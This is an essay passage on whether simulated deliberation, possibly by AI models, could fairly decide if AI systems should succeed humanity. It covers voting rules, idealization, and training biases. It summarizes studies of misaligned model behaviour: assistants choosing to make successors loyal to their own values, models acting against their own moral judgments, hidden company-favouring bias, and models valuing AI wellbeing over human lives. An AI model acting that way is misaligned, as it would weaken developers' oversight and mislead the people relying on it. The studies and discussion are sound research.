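People sometimes learn what they think of an arrangement only by living under it. In 1893 New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. The arguments for it were already old, as were predictions that it would ruin family life. People elsewhere could then look at a country that had tried it. People may also need to live with AI systems sharing power before they know what they think of it. Someone who feared a loss of dignity might hardly notice the change, and someone who welcomed it might feel useless after ten years. A simulation can predict these reactions, but no one has yet had the experience that would test the predictions.

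Generational change is harder to assess. A debate that lasts 208 days leaves out everyone who would have been born during the century, including people who grew up with AI companions and found them ordinary. Leaving them out loses something valuable if they would see AI minds with less prejudice, but it avoids a source of drift if they would just accept whatever surrounded them as children. People who disagree about succession will probably disagree about this too, because supporters can call a growing acceptance of AI successors moral progress and opponents can call it surrender.

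People also know very little about how AI systems would behave if they ran their own affairs for a long time. One objection to succession is that AI systems might displace humanity and then stagnate. People could partly test this in a few months, because a society made up only of AI systems could go through many generations of work and argument in that time. But they would have to watch in real time to see how such a society would treat humans who live alongside it for decades.

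Evidence about consciousness may be the hardest kind to get faster. A language model that learned from human descriptions of pain will produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything, so asking it whether it feels pain settles very little. Progress may need better theories of consciousness in humans and animals. Those theories would have to be tested on living brains, and speeding up the debate would not speed up the tests.

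An AI might also need to be conscious to do the reflecting. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that an AI that can't feel pleasure or pain might be unable to understand why one is good and the other bad. One reply is that models learn human intuitions from human text, and current models do classify pointless agony as bad. Another is that if moral insight requires consciousness, people should build conscious AI systems to do the reflecting. If the question is succession, this would give potential successors a part in the decision, and the builders would first need a way to tell whether a machine was conscious.

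A fast reflection could pause whenever it reached a question that needed evidence, but waiting would then take up nearly all the time. With ten pauses of five years each, the process would last more than 50 years, and making the already fast debate a thousand times faster would save less than seven months.

### Whether more thinking improves moral judgment

Compressing a century of debate is useful only if later conclusions tend to be better than earlier ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) with thinking mode on and off, without changing their weights. Gemini's thinking was set to its minimum instead of off. Each model answered 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority answer.

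Thinking rarely changed the verdict. It did so in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models more often changed the moral theory they claimed to apply, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Agreement among the five barely changed, rising from 0.78 to 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

On the 21 scenarios where the five models had disagreed without thinking, such as torture to find a ticking bomb, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose with thinking from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from −0.05 to 0.36, and Madur warns that the result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of comparisons in the study. Some of the increase may also come from selecting scenarios on which the models had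 disagreed, since a second run would usually show a little less disagreement even without thinking. Similarly, thinking broke the consensus on four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed.

Thinking also made three of the models more consistent when a scenario changed only a detail such as someone's race or age. There were only ten such cases, and the number with inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen.

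The experiment had no answer key, so it can't show whether the judgments got better. The models also did very little thinking. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, or about ten seconds of talk at the assembly's pace, and Qwen averaged 2,639, or about thirteen minutes. No one can repeat the comparison on Opus 5.5, because its thinking can't be turned off.

Two other studies measured agreement with average opinion and consistency, both of which are easy to mistake for better judgment. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Models with extended reasoning came closer to average human preferences, though the advantage shrank as models got larger. Average opinion would have been a poor guide in Aristotle's Athens, and a long reflection is partly meant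 to find out where average opinion is wrong. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) found that two models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, made choices closer to their own moral judgments when they thought about what was at stake before acting. That consistency is valuable if a model's judgment was good to begin with. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same difficulty for reflection in general, since careful reasoning might make someone's beliefs consistent but still leave them wrong because their starting views were wrong.

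Longer thinking can even do harm. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, found that returns diminish as models reason for longer, and that extended reasoning is sometimes associated with abandoning a correct answer. They could detect this because they knew the correct answers, but in a debate about succession no one could tell whether a late change of mind was an insight or a mistake.

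### Open-ended questions

Reflection on succession would take much longer than answering a dilemma and would have no fixed list of options. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on work more like this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities of language models and one on detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

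They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own, but they gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches in the first fourteen hours and tried no new ones after that, although it had more than 100 hours left. Both finished with over half their model budget unspent.

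More criticism didn't improve the papers. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. More reasoning did help, since earlier trial runs without it had produced worse papers. The team suspects that more reasoning within each step might help further, but that extra days would mostly have produced longer papers with the same flaws.

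The first agent stopped looking for new directions after five hours, about 3.5% of its six days. If a simulated century of debate followed the same pattern, the debaters would stop looking in the fourth year. They might spend the other 96 years qualifying what they already believed, and the model's first impressions would then have a large influence on whether humanity is succeeded, and by whom. A verdict with enough qualifications might also count as no agreement, in which case Yudkowsky's rules leave humans in place.

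Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the study. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may be better at starting again when an idea fails.

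## Choosing the idealization procedure

The designers of an idealization procedure must choose who is in the starting group, what those people learn and experience, which of their attitudes count as errors, and how much they may change. They must also decide how to word the question, when to stop, how to count the answers, and what happens if there is no agreement. Each choice can change the verdict even if every deliberator reasons well.

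### A vote among 100 deliberators

If 100 deliberators split like the parliament of moral theories that Bentham's Bulldog imagines, 50 are totalists, 30 hold person-affecting views and 20 support critical-level theories. On person-affecting views, only effects on particular people count, so creating a happy person benefits no one.

Suppose succession would lead to a trillion AI successors, each with a welfare of 10, and the alternative is a future of 10 billion humans, each with a welfare of 50. The totalists compare 10 trillion units of welfare with 500 billion and vote for succession. The person-affecting group expects succession to make living people worse off and votes against it.

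The critical-level group subtracts the threshold from the welfare of each life. With a threshold of 5, succession is worth 5 trillion and the human future 450 billion, so the group votes for succession, which wins 70 to 30. With a threshold of 20, each successor's life counts as −10, so succession is worth −10 trillion and the human future 300 billion. The group then votes against succession, and the result is a 50–50 tie that the default has to settle. The group's vote switches at a threshold of about 9.6, and measuring welfare could not show whether the right threshold is above or below that.

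In both votes, the designers treated attachment to the human species as a bias and removed it. Suppose they rerun the first vote but let deliberators keep this attachment as a value. A totalist who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake will change sides if they value that survival at more than the 9.5 trillion units by which succession was ahead. If 40 of the 50 totalists change sides, succession loses 30 to 70.

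| Threshold | Species attachment | Votes for and against succession | Simple majority | Succession needs two-thirds | Keeping humans needs two-thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Removed | 70–30 | Succession | Succession | Succession |
| High | Removed | 50–50 | Default decides | Humans stay | Succession |
| Low | Kept | 30–70 | Humans stay | Humans stay | Humans stay |
| High | Kept | 10–90 | Humans stay | Humans stay | Humans stay |

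A two-thirds rule changes the outcome only in the tie, where the result depends on which side has to reach two-thirds. In the 70–30 case, succession would still win under a simple majority if 19 supporters switched sides, but under a two-thirds rule it would fail if four did. It makes sense to set the higher bar for the irreversible option, but that choice is itself a judgment about succession.

### The starting group

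All 100 deliberators began as humans. If the designers added 50 AI systems that all favoured succession, the 50–50 tie would become 100–50, which is exactly two-thirds, and the 30–70 defeat would become an 80–70 win. AI systems might not vote as a bloc, and some might not want to inherit anything. But developers can copy them, so if every copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could choose the verdict. Treating all copies of a model as one deliberator would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how different two copies must become before they count separately.

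The designers must also choose the point in each person's life from which to idealize them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued against the theory that what is good for someone is whatever they would prefer if they were fully informed. He objected, among other things, that people's outlooks change as they age, so each person has many possible ideal advisers, who may disagree. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining them requires another rule. Someone might be excited about AI successors at 25 but protective of the human future at 40, after having children. If many people changed in this way, idealizing everyone from age 25 could be enough to swing the vote toward succession.

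### What the deliberators learn

Correcting factual mistakes, such as Fred's mistake about the diamond in Yudkowsky's example, is the least controversial kind of improvement. Someone might support AI successors only because they believe the successors would have feelings. If they learned that this was false, they would presumably change their vote without changing what they care about.

Experiences are harder to choose fairly. One designer might have every deliberator spend a simulated year among brilliant, joyful AI minds, while another might have them raise a child in the last human generation. Both experiences could teach people something true, but they would probably move votes in opposite directions. It can also be hard to tell whether an experience has led people to discover something or made them addicted. After a long stay in a machine that produces bliss, for example, most people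 might think such bliss is the highest good.

A natural solution is to supply every relevant experience. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, notes that people often think they could evaluate their options if they had enough information about all of them at once. Sobel doubts that anyone could have this, arguing that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent fifty years as a monk can't then find out what it is like to have been a gambler from the start.

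The designers could erase the deliberator's memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that a person who suddenly remembers thousands of lives might go mad, and would judge those lives from a viewpoint very different from any they had while living them.

*Against utilitarianism*, a blog post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, rejects the premise that an ideal adviser must never make a mistake. Some questions depend on computations that no machine can be guaranteed to finish, so requiring perfection would rule out every moral theory. An adviser who is allowed some mistakes can also do without some experiences. The post describes a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who wants a ranking of lives to be accurate but does not require perfect precision, and compares the task to ranking flavours of ice cream. It also describes a thesis by Anton Tupa, who thinks someone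 can judge a life from facts about it without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. A commenter adds that if equally well-informed versions of a person rank two lives differently, the lives may be incomparable.

These replies seem good enough for choosing a career. They help less with succession, where an imprecise method is safe only if the vote isn't close. Calling the human and AI futures incomparable would be another way of failing to agree.

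### Whether attachment to humanity is a bias

A bias in estimating someone's weight is a tendency to miss the true figure. Attachment to one's own species might be a bias in the same sense if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are no such truths, the designers need another way to decide whether that attachment is a bias.

The procedure could remove any attitude that a person disowns, like Fred's wish to kill Steve. Most people who want humanity to continue don't disown that desire, so the procedure would keep it. Supporters of succession can reply that slaveholders didn't disown their prejudices either.

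The designers could instead remove attitudes with a suspicious origin. For example, someone may lose their passion for a cause when they discover that they took it up only to impress a friend. Evolution probably explains much of people's attachment to humanity, but it also helps explain why they love their children and hate pain. A rule against evolved attitudes would therefore remove nearly everything they care about.

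A better rule is to remove the false beliefs that support an attitude and keep whatever is left. If someone opposes AI successors only because they think machines can't suffer, and machines can in fact suffer, their opposition should disappear. If they still want humans to exist once they know all the facts, the procedure should keep that preference. But nobody yet knows whether machines can suffer, so the designers might have to guess.

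Requiring deliberators to have consistent values could also remove the attachment indirectly. A person might care about everyone's welfare equally and also want humanity to survive even if its survival lowers total welfare. A procedure that makes them resolve every conflict between principles favors the simpler principle. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people who think rationality requires coherence should welcome this pressure, and that if rationality doesn't require it, the pressure won't affect AI systems that are good at philosophy. That may be true of free reflection, but it doesn't help if the designers require coherence.

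### How far a deliberator may change

Knowing everything relevant to succession might take a mind much larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to build vast arrays of tiny mirrored machines, for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand. He would rather make a world of happy puppies. The larger version tells him this would be a terrible mistake, and he can't tell whether that version has found something precious or has stopped being him.

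With this much enhancement, the designers would turn humans into beings very like the proposed successors and then ask them whether such beings should succeed humanity. Sobel also objects that an ideal adviser used to a far richer existence might think the original person would be better off dead, just as someone might despair of life after a severe brain injury because they remember life before it. Enhanced deliberators might likewise favor succession only because human lives looked poor next to their own.

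One answer is that the adviser could judge ordinary people's lives using an accurate model of how those people experience them. Another is that an adviser who found ordinary life inadequate would recommend improving people, not killing them. But if the improvement made everyone as strange as the adviser, the result would be hard to distinguish from succession.

Deliberators who change too much may also lose the ability to see what is at stake. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He compares this with a complaint about the political philosopher John Rawls, whose imaginary people choose rules for society without knowing their own place in it. Critics thought they were too detached from any actual life to choose anything. Similarly, human love and courage may depend on people being mortal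 and needing one another. A deliberator who was no longer mortal or dependent might be a poor judge of whether to give up that love and courage.

The designers could limit change by limiting what the deliberators may recommend. The philosopher Peter Railton held that something is good for a person if their fully informed self, contemplating their situation, would want them to want it. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that this informed self can't reasonably want the person to want something they have no rational way of coming to want. Its advice is therefore limited by the information it could reliably pass on. If the designers adopted this limit, they would discard any argument for or against succession that the deliberators couldn't explain to living people. This would protect people from alien conclusions, but it would exclude sound arguments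 that were too difficult for humans to follow.

### Wording, counting and stopping

In the tied vote, the 30 person-affecting deliberators opposed succession because it would harm living people. Suppose the question were instead "Should AI systems inherit the future after everyone alive today has lived out their natural life?" Some of the 30 might still object, since people can care about what happens after they die. But if all 30 thought that no particular person would gain or lose, they would abstain. Succession would then win 50 to 20, with 71% of the votes cast. The new wording would turn a tie into a two-thirds majority without anyone changing their moral views. Succession would still fail if the rule required two-thirds of all 100 deliberators.

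A yes-or-no question also leaves out possible compromises, so the designers decide whether the deliberators can consider any. According to Bentham's Bulldog, the best future on a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value a totalist could have obtained. The critical-level group also has a lot to lose, so both groups might prefer a compromise to risking a vote. For example, humans could keep the solar system while AI systems used distant space. The person-affecting group might accept this because living people would lose nothing, and the totalists would give up only a tiny share of the resources. The critical-level group would still object if the distant lives were below their threshold, but 80 deliberators might agree where only 50 had before.

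The stopping rule can favour succession even if every reflection is fair, because people can ask again after a no but may not be able to after a yes. If each reflection has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving succession, the chance of at least one wrong yes in 20 reflections is 64%. A limit of three attempts, like the one Yudkowsky proposed, would keep that chance to 14%. The designers could also require a larger majority each time someone asks again.

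Ending a single reflection on a fixed date might cut off a good argument. Waiting until opinions settle avoids this, but they may settle only because the deliberators have stopped looking for new ideas, as the AI agents did after a few hours in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Opinions may also never settle. Very open-minded deliberators may keep waiting for the right answer to become obvious, when at some point they have to commit to one that doesn't feel obvious.

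### What happens without agreement

The usual default is to leave humans in charge, since people who have kept control can still give it up later. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this would preserve much. Unless someone locks values in, they will drift over long periods toward whatever spreads most easily. Keeping humans as the main decision-makers forever would also take a great deal of central coordination, because AI systems would be much more capable. A reflection could therefore end without agreement and leave humans in charge, and a succession that no one chose could still follow.

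This is a good reason to specify more than "humans stay". The designers could say who protects the arrangement, how AI systems may be used in the meantime, and when people will consider the question again. But it doesn't justify making succession the default. If the deliberators can't agree on an irreversible step, going ahead anyway would leave them unable to act on whatever they might learn later.

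### Carlsmith's argument that there may be no answer

Carlsmith argues that even with more information and time, people might not reach the same conclusions, so all these choices could remain important. He also argues that there may be no fact about what a person "really" values beyond what they would conclude under one procedure or another.

Carlsmith starts with a robot whose program contains the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Engineers could make the robot much more intelligent and check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such programmed goal, only a mix of desires, habits and intuitions, many of which conflict. On the view he is examining, idealization creates a definite set of values from this mix, so there is no earlier set to check the result against.

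A person could become fully informed in many ways, and the way they do so might affect their conclusions. An early book or friendship can change how someone reacts to everything afterwards. Even a fully informed person would have to choose between conflicting values, because knowing what will happen doesn't settle what to want for its own sake. The procedure's designers could settle that choice by requiring deliberators to be calm, empathetic or vividly imaginative. But they would have to explain why a calm judgment about humanity's extinction is better than an anguished one, and their explanation would depend on their own values.

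*Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch asking why anyone who holds this kind of view should idealize at all. People replace a watch's flat battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a deliberator's conclusion makes succession right or wrong, it is hard to say why a well-rested deliberator is better than a tired one.

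Someone who believes in independent moral truths can answer Enoch easily by saying that some procedures are better than others at finding those truths. But they would still have to work out which procedures are better, with no known answers to test them against. So in practice, the designers face much the same problem on either view.

### Convergence, averaging and personal choice

The most hopeful reply is that most reasonable procedures might reach the same conclusions. Carlsmith allows for this, and thinks even partial agreement could be useful. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Reflection might similarly rule out some successors, such as cruel ones. It is much less likely to settle whether kind and happy AI systems should replace humans who would rather carry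 on, because the answer to that question depends most on the disputed choices of procedure.

Some people would still act as if the procedures converge. If the procedures do agree, they argue, following one leads to the right answer, and if they don't, no answer was better than any other, so nothing is lost. This may be true for someone with no firm views about succession, but someone who is already sure that humanity should continue could lose something they care about deeply by following a procedure whose result was arbitrary.

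Averaging over procedures makes the verdict less sensitive to any one of them, but the designers still have to choose the weights. If the four versions in the table are weighted equally, so that removing species attachment counts as much as keeping it, average support for succession is 40 votes out of 100 and it loses. With equal weight on the two thresholds, average support is 60 when the attachment is removed and 20 when it is kept. If the designers gave removal a weight of p, average support would be 60p + 20(1 − p), which is more than 50 when p is above 0.75. A designer who set p to their confidence that the attachment is a bias would therefore get a majority for succession at 80% but not at 70%.

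The designers could also let each person choose how they will be idealized. Some people would accept a procedure that might change almost any of their beliefs, while others would protect a few convictions from the start. Both choices can be reasonable, since someone who is unsure of their beliefs has a lot to gain from open-ended reflection and someone who is sure has more to lose. Letting people choose respects their own standards better than the alternatives do, but it would also let them lock in a false belief before they had heard the evidence against it.

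If the 40 wavering totalists in the example chose to protect their attachment to humanity, succession would lose 30 to 70. The result would then depend mostly on how people feel about their species today, which the reflection was meant to examine. Since everyone shares one future, the designers would still need a common rule for counting votes and a default.

### Letting an idealized group choose

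The designers could also let an idealized panel choose the procedure. Wiser people might notice faults that the designers had missed. But the designers would first need a procedure for idealizing the panel.

In the example, suppose that panel members vote for whichever procedure gives the verdict they prefer, and that the threshold is low. A panel without species attachment would vote 70 to 30 to remove it from everyone else, while a panel that had kept it would vote 70 to 30 to let everyone else keep it, so each procedure would pass a two-thirds vote by the panel it produced. Carlsmith makes the same point with the example of someone brainwashed into valuing only paperclips, who would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

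Combining the panels doesn't help. With 100 members from each, 100 would vote to remove the attachment and 100 to keep it. A higher panel could break the tie, but someone would have to decide how to idealize its members too. The same problem arises in choosing how many copies of a person to use and how long they should think. If ten copies think for a thousand years, someone can always ask whether a hundred copies thinking for a million years would have found a mistake. Coherent extrapolated volition, in which the first extrapolation determines the rules for the next, also faces this problem.

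The panel would still help catch some mistakes. Its members might find that a simulated experience had manipulated them, or that a vote-counting rule could produce a result everyone hated. A procedure that its own panel rejects is probably bad, but the panel's approval proves very little, particularly when people disagree about values and each side thinks the other has gone wrong. The designers have to stop somewhere, and the best place may be a starting procedure that living people can understand and argue about before anyone knows the result.

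### When a procedure leaves the question open

A procedure doesn't prejudge succession if it could return either verdict and the result doesn't depend on a choice that the two sides dispute. New facts can sometimes stop a disputed choice from affecting the result. If each successor had a welfare of 100 instead of 10, the critical-level group would favour succession at either threshold. If the successors felt nothing, all 100 deliberators would vote against succession under each of the four procedures in the table. The designers could then report a firm no without first deciding whether attachment to humanity is a bias. Trying many procedures at once could show whether a real verdict is this stable.

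A firm yes would be harder to get. Even if the successors were much happier, the person-affecting group would object to any harm to living people, and some totalists might value humanity's survival more than any amount of extra welfare. To win under every procedure, the proposal would probably have to offer existing humans a secure future.

Where the facts don't help in choosing the rules, people who favour succession and people who oppose it could write them together before the reflection begins. They could test each rule by asking whether they would accept it if it helped the other side. Someone who wants to remove human attachment to humans, for instance, should also be willing to remove an AI system's preference for AI systems. If they still can't agree about species attachment, they could run the reflection with and without it and treat opposite verdicts as no agreement. Humans would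 then stay in charge until a fixed date, when the reflection would be repeated. The people writing the rules should acknowledge in them that this gives opponents of succession an advantage, but supporters would lose only time as long as the later reflection took place.

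## Choosing the model and its training data

Even if both sides accept the rules, the verdict may depend on which language model plays the deliberators. In the example with 100 deliberators and a low threshold, succession won 70 to 30 without species attachment and lost 30 to 70 once 40 totalists put humanity's survival first. If a model underestimated people's attachment to humanity, so that only 19 of those 40 changed sides, succession would win 51 to 49. Such an error could come from the moral views or the writing about AI in the pretraining corpus, or from later training.

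### How training affects a deliberator's answer

Suppose the designers ask a model to speak for a 60-year-old farmer in northern Nigeria. If the training data contains little writing by such farmers, the model has to rely on what journalists and academics wrote about them, or on how people argue in general. The views on AI it attributes to the farmer might come from films and forum posts the farmer has never seen. Later training then usually makes the model more likely to give answers that suit a polite assistant.

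One common training method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If this works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model has a 60% chance of answering no when asked whether humanity should be succeeded, and the reward for no is 2β higher than the reward for yes. Training then raises the odds of a no from 1.5 to about 11, a 92% chance. If a different corpus had given the model a 20% chance of answering no, the same training would raise it to 65%. Later training can therefore change the majority answer and still leave much of the corpus's influence in place.

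The rewards often come from another language model, which developers train to predict the answers people prefer. This reward model can also inherit biases from its own pretraining corpus. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that training on more examples of human preferences reduced these biases, but one kind of reward model still treated words about agency very differently from words about communion after more than 630,000 examples.

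### Whose moral views the corpus contains

About a fifth of the world's people speak English, but English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. People who write a lot online tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, and nearly all web text is from the last thirty years. Christian arguments for humanity's special place are easier to find in English than arguments from traditions passed on mostly by speech, such as those about what the living owe their ancestors, which are much rarer and often come from outsiders. Adding older books would add more views from earlier periods, including arguments for slavery.

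In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models described the values of different countries on six dimensions. Their descriptions clustered near the middle of almost every scale and differed markedly from real survey results. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also found that models lack the variety and contradictions of real populations, and attributes this to the policies developers apply in later training. A model like this would probably leave out people at both extremes, such as those who consider succession blasphemous and those who are eager for it.

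These measurements are less reliable than they seem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these trivial changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Some of the reported Western bias may therefore come from the layout of the questionnaire. This would still be a problem for a reflection, because a deliberator that changes sides when the options are reordered isn't representing any culture. Newer models may be more consistent.

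### What people have written about AI

The corpus also contains many arguments about succession itself, some of them made by AI characters in fiction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down the arguments in the debate over AI risk, counts seven in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species, all on the pessimistic side. Philosophers have also written for the other side. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that AI agents built on language models already have wellbeing, whether or not they are conscious. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), support for letting AI succeed humanity has grown in recent years, so newer corpora probably contain more of it than older ones.

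Text like this can change how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a small model with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most AI-related documents, replacing about 9% of the corpus. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, equal to about 1% of the corpus, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, the assistant designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values.

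| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can more easily correct a model's bad behaviour if that behaviour appeared often in its earlier training data. So nobody can predict the direction of a model's bias just by counting the documents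 on each side.

In these scenarios, good behaviour largely means leaving humans in control. Training on documents that teach this would make an AI adviser safer, but every admirable AI in them declines to take over. Tice and colleagues measured what an AI assistant would do and didn't ask whether humanity should be succeeded. Still, if the same documents affected a simulated human's idea of how a good AI behaves, they could reduce support for succession before the debate began.

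Removing text about AI might not be enough, because *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that models also pick up attitudes from human characters. In one experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language hinted at whether they enjoyed it. They never stated a preference, so a filter that looked for opinions would have missed the hints. When a model trained on these stories had to choose between helping with a spreadsheet and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like such work and 16% if they had seemed to dislike it.

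Another experiment was about longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a moral priority. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one character defended either future generations or people alive today. Objects such as a Yale sweatshirt linked that character to either an elite or a non-elite university. They then asked the model 16 open questions about moral priorities and gave it 24 choices between charities.

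| Version of GPT-4.1 | Future-focused answers to open questions | Probability of choosing the future-focused charity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the stories | 25.2% | 16.3% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% | 69.2% |
| Elite characters defend future generations | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Elite characters defend people alive today | 21.1% | 44.8% |

The model moved toward the views of the elite characters, although only the university names distinguished them. According to *Story Imprinting*, this happens because the assistant tends to copy characters who resemble it, and it seems to resemble graduates of famous universities. If pretraining works the same way, a corpus could contain as many views from poor people as from rich people and still give the rich more influence. The evidence about pretraining is indirect, because the researchers used a model that had already been trained, and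 their stories were very artificial, each mentioning the university five to eight times.

Longtermism also doesn't settle whether humanity should be succeeded. Someone who cares about future generations might want to protect humanity from extinction, or to fill the galaxy with happy AI systems.

### What later training adds

Developers can start from the same pretrained weights and produce assistants that behave differently under pressure. *Principled Under Pressure* tested this with 248 scenarios, in which a model first judged what someone else should do and then, in a separate conversation, acted in that person's place. In one scenario, a hospital worker could keep her job by reporting a false waiting time. OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in a fifth of the scenarios that passed the study's checks. Meta's Llama-3.1 showed a similar gap between judgment and action. Tulu 3, which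 another developer built from the same pretrained Llama weights, showed no detectable gap, so the difference between those two must come from later training.

Thinking before acting made OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1 more consistent, but mainly by bringing them closer to the stated rule. OLMo-3 moved toward the rule even when following it would harm someone who wasn't present. If developers have taught a model that humans must stay in charge, deliberating longer might likewise make the model follow that rule more closely without examining whether it is right.

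Training a model to care about itself could have the opposite effect. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared models trained on beliefs and dispositions that would help them flourish, if they are the kind of thing that can flourish, with models trained on ones meant to reduce the danger to humanity. It found a substantial trade-off between the two aims. A developer who wants to treat AI systems well might therefore produce a deliberator that is more sympathetic to successors.

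Later training can also hide a bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely an AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude models gave lower probabilities to users considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than to users considering investing in OpenAI. A model's answers and visible reasoning may not acknowledge such an influence. A biased model could decide the vote on succession just by slightly skewing its estimate of whether the successors would be conscious.

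### Do models favour AI over humans?

The most alarming evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. From these choices, they estimated each outcome's utility, a number that is higher the more often a model prefers that outcome. They then fitted the curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utilities of N units of a good, such as N years of healthy life for a particular person. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities at which their utilities are equal. They report that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans.

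The logarithm makes these rates very sensitive to differences between the curves. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. When d is 2.3a, the rate is ten to one, but halving d reduces it to about three to one. A moderate change in how a model interprets the question can therefore turn a mild preference into a shocking one.

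This seems to have happened. The original wording asked which of two pieces of news the model would prefer, without making clear that choosing to save one group meant the other would die. Someone reran the experiment on human lives and found that GPT-4o traded about 6.2 American lives for one Japanese life with the original wording, but 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. Khan and colleagues also found that some of the main results disappeared when models could answer that they were indifferent. In an informal test on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the model's answers placed a much higher value on years of healthy life for "you" when no note said that "you" meant an AI assistant. The apparent selfishness may partly come from a model answering as the human who usually says "you" or "I" in its training text.

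Other studies tested whether models prefer model-written text, a narrower question than how they value humans relative to AI. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, had models choose between products or research papers when a human had described one and a model had described the other. In the later published version of the experiment, models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to see whether models particularly liked their own writing. The estimated advantage was only 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so models seem to share a preference for the way models write in general.

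In a debate on succession, that taste would help whichever side let an AI write its speeches. It would favour successors only if their supporters used AI more. The designers could reduce the bias by having one model rewrite every argument in the same style. Labelling a text as AI-written may have the opposite effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that models judging literary passages picked the AI-written one about half the time without labels, 40% of the time when a neutral label identified its author as AI, and 63% when the label falsely named a human.

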